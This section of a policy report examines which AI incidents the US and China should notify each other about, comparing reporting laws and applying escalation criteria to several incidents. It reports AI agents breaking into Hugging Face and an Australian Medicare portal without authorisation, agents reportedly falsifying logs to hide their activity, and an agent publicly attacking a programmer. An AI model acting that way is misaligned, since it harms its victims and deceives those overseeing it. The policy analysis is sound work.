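On the same figures, if no notice arrives, Chinese officials' estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack rises from 30 per cent to 56 per cent, because they would have expected an honest government to send one. But Washington might be silent only because the company had not told it yet. Slow reporting by American companies could therefore make an accident look more like an attack than it would have without the channel.

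## Deciding which AI incidents to report

A government can usually pass on only what its own AI companies have told it, and its officials need a rule for which of those reports to send abroad. Without one, a duty officer has to decide at night whether odd log entries are worth revealing to a rival, and will usually think it safer to wait until morning. A clear rule also gives Beijing less reason to treat silence about a minor break-in as a sign of guilt.

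Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The two governments have not published a threshold. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether it has been crossed, can block joint action, as they say it has in climate negotiations. It would therefore help if diplomats chose triggers that engineers can confirm from logs.

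### What companies must tell their governments

The European Union, California, New York and China all have reporting rules, but they define an incident quite differently:

| Rule | What counts | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National regulators |
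| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for theft of weights | The EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
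| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services; as in California for the 24-hour report |
| China, cyber incidents | Attacks, faults and leaks above set sizes, such as data on a million people | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Cyberspace regulator, or the sector's regulator and police |
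| China, generative AI | Illegal content and illegal use | None stated | The responsible authorities |

The EU AI Act has separate incident-reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed its rules for those systems until at least December 2027. For general-purpose models, the Act's only deadline is "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines, but signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused.

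The rules differ most over stolen model weights. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists weight theft among the Code's serious incidents, even if no one is hurt. The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", although the GCSP article described the bill as covering such thefts too. Using a stolen frontier model to rob banks would not trigger that clause if no one was hurt. Another clause covers financial damage, but only above a billion dollars in a single incident.

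New York copied California's definition and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that period starts once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company can't delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

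California's officials may send an incident report to the federal government after considering trade secrets and national security, but they don't have to, and New York's officials have similar discretion. In China, a provincial office that learns of a major cyber incident must inform the national regulator within an hour. The Chinese government is therefore likely to learn of the incidents its rules cover sooner than the US government would. Those rules mainly concern an operator's own networks and data, so a Chinese laboratory whose AI agent broke into a foreign company might have no clear duty to report it.

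Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a US reporting duty that would suit a channel better. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", which argues with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, for example in cyberattacks. Anything that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the company would have 24 hours to tell a government agency. The definition would adapt to each new model, but companies could reduce their reporting by claiming very little, so the agency would need to review the cases. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would miss accidents that happen in tests before release.

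The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain an incident's cause immediately. The EU Code largely avoids this by letting companies give the full explanation after the first report. A company updates its report every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

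### The convention that followed Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The rest of the world found out on 28 April, after a worker at a Swedish power station set off a radiation alarm. Moscow confirmed the accident that evening. Within five months, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the IAEA, and the Soviet Union had signed it.

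The convention applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and exactly where. It then sends details such as the probable cause and the weather as they become available. Governments do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may.

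Few accidents have tested the convention. Japan contacted the IAEA within hours of the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima plant in March 2011, but South Korea complained the next month that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. The more worrying case came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments about the source, and none admitted to an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source.

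The amounts of radioactive material that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report the accident even if the material was its own. The country that has the accident decides whether it matters to anyone else. An AI rule that covered only "serious" incidents would leave the same decision to the country where the incident happened, and it would be harder to enforce because other countries don't have monitors that would detect a stolen model, as they do for radiation.

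### Diseases that countries must always report

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations specify in advance some of the events that governments must report. The older version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it did not cover SARS, a new disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002. China first reported the outbreak to the WHO in February 2003. The revised regulations, which governments adopted in 2005, therefore combine a list with a general test.

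A country must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, and human influenza of a new type. A single case is enough. For other events, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

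The country has 48 hours to assess the event. If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, it must notify the WHO within another 24 hours. The WHO can also ask the government to confirm news reports and other unofficial information, and the government should send a first reply within 24 hours.

The regulations have worked unevenly. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January. The reply was late, but the power to ask was still useful. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. After seeing this, a government would hesitate to report the next variant. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by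 having each side promise not to impose sanctions because of what a notice reveals.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether rules of this kind would catch real AI incidents. They considered 27 factors from AI law and from fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria:

| Criterion | Question |
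|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together |
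| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least severe (level 4 of 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

An incident that fails either of the first two criteria goes no further. One that meets the third is escalated at once, meaning that it needs international coordination. Severe harm that spreads across borders also leads to escalation, while a near miss leads to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded:

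| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage with Claude Code by the group GTG-1002 | Escalate |
| Sexualised fake images made with Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Fake news campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
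| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The Israeli case was discarded under the second criterion because existing AI rules exclude military use. That doesn't mean the incident was harmless, and Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own. The United States and China shouldn't copy the military exclusion unless their planned military memorandum covers AI.

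The ricin case failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. So it was never assessed under the eighth, although it looked like a near miss because the Indian authorities stopped the alleged plot. If investigators had found that a chatbot helped make the poison, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation. A reporting rule should therefore let governments send a provisional notice while they check whether AI was involved. In the school shooting, AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it.

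The most important finding is that a rule requiring confirmed harm before an incident is reported may never apply to stolen models. The developer can see the theft but usually not what the thief does next, and a hospital that the thief attacks sees the damage but doesn't know which model caused it. Neither can establish that the theft led to an injury. Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the effect. They criticise the EU AI Act and SB 53 on this point, though the EU Code closes the gap over stolen weights for companies that have signed it.

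Some harms are also too small to report one at a time. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, and a rule that assessed each image separately would have missed the scale. EU financial rules already require banks to add up related computer failures. Psychological harm is harder to report because it has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of risks such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the normal rate of such harms and reporting unusual increases. That seems right, but those reports belong in regular talks rather than on an emergency line.

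The test is small, and the people who wrote the criteria also chose the incidents and judged the results. Some of those judgements are debatable. The paper says the fake images and the psychological harm were escalated because of their combined severity, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. It is also unclear which of the three immediate triggers the Claude Code case met. The paper is better evidence of where reporting rules fail than of how well these eight criteria would work.

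### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are closer to what a US–China channel would handle. Gomez and colleagues did not assess either one, so the results here are this report's own application of their published criteria, and another assessor might disagree.

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. AI clearly caused the breach, and no exclusion applies to a civilian test. The agents attacked a company without authorisation, which is a loss of developer control on any ordinary reading, so the third criterion leads to escalation. If an assessor decided that OpenAI had kept control because it could still shut the agents down, the breach would probably lead to an alert as a near miss, since other developers run similar tests.

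The second case is the Australian government's Medicare portal, which an OpenAI agent accessed on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. Escalation is easier to justify here, because an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's system and the company didn't know for at least six weeks. The incident would probably merit an alert even without the third criterion. The fourth criterion would have linked the two breaches, but only after August, because OpenAI didn't know about the earlier breach when the later one happened.

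| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI cause it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does an exclusion apply? | No | No |
| Did the developer lose control? | Yes, on most readings | Yes |
| Result | Escalate | Escalate |
| Result if the developer kept control | Alert | Alert |

California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the Medicare breach, because there is no sign that it killed or injured anyone. It is less clear whether the law would have covered the Hugging Face breach. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and SB 53 covers models that deceive their developer to avoid monitoring. But the law excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe.

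A stricter deadline would have shortened the delay only partly in the Medicare case. The report reached the government 84 days after the breach. If OpenAI had reported the breach within 24 hours of learning of it, the delay would still have been 45 to 75 days, depending on when in August it found out. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the breach, when no reporting deadline could have started, so companies also need to monitor what their agents do.

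The victim of an AI attack may know about it before the AI's developer does. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage in August 2026, the Hugging Face attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded on the 20th that its agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have known about the attack for a week before Washington had anything to report. The channel should therefore let a government ask whether an agent belongs to the other country, much as code ATOM 555 let Moscow or Washington ask about an unexplained nuclear incident.

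### Too many notices or too few

A low threshold catches more incidents but buries them among trivial ones, as the Frontier Model Forum warns about broad definitions. A high threshold keeps the line quiet but leaves out events that the other side could still have stopped. Suppose American companies notice 2,000 AI anomalies a year, of which ten matter to China. The numbers are invented:

| What Washington reports | Notices a year | Important incidents included | Chance that Beijing investigates each notice in time | Important incidents dealt with |
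|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every anomaly | 2,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Listed events and serious near misses | 60 | 9 | 90% | 8 |
| Confirmed serious harm | 5 | 3 | 100% | 3, after the harm |

Reporting every anomaly works worst because the staff in Beijing can't keep up, even though the reports include all ten important incidents. It would also give a rival a detailed list of American companies' weaknesses. Everyone reads notices sent only after harm is confirmed, but by then the victims have already found the problem.

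The middle rule could copy the structure of the health regulations. Each government would always report the theft of a frontier model's weights and any case of an AI agent from its country entering the other's systems without permission. Officials would report any other incident they judged to meet at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it is likely to spread across the border, or it is likely to look like an attack. Less urgent near misses could wait for the regular talks. The governments should review the list every year because a fixed list can miss new dangers, as the one in the old health regulations did.

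The United States and China should find it easier to agree on a duty to report intrusions than a duty to report stolen weights, because both are developing agents and both have networks to protect. The duty to report stolen weights would fall mostly on the United States, since most Chinese models are already public, and China would learn from each notice that a valuable copy had been stolen. The United States might reasonably accept this duty only for thefts by non-state actors, or only when it had reason to think the copy was in China or aimed at Chinese targets.
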